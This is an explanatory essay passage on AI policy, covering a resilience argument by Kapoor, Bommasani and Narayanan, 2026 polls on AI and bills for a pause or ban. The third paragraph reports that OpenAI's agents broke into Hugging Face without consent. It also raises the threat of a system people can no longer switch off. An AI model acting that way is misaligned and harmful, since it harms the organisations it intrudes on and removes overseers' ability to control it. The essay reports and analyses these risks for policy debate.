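In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended ones. They reject both a future dominated by superintelligence and the status quo as starting points for policy. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

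Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Hospitals can keep working when their computers fail, software companies can repair flaws before attackers use them, and laboratories can refuse to make dangerous DNA for unknown customers. These measures protect against threats that an American pause would not stop, such as a Chinese model, a stolen model or a small developer below every threshold. They also don't require agreement on how close superintelligence is.

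If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace, society will probably see many moderate failures before a very large one, and reporting will have time to work. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this view well. Slow organisations delay the benefits of AI because they have to decide to adopt it, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without its consent, and attacks can spread as fast as the software runs. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI too, and weakest for a system that people can no longer switch off. Advocates of a pause have little reason to oppose resilience, since a pause would give institutions more time to prepare.

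### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys with different questions and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

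These answers make Trump's position look unpopular, but they do not show support for a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could favour Amodei's evaluators, California's speed limits or Sanders's ban. "Somewhat concerned" covers both people who would give up a lot to reduce the risk and people who rarely think about it. Neither question mentioned China, delayed medicines or the loss of a tool the respondent uses at work, and support for a pause might fall if people had to weigh these drawbacks.

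Congress has not shown that it would follow public opinion and pass a ban. When Sanders announced his bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would receive, though Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon had already found common ground in opposing data centres. Casar's narrower bill may have a better chance, partly because members of Congress can vote to stop AI from building its own successors without banning the chatbots their constituents use.
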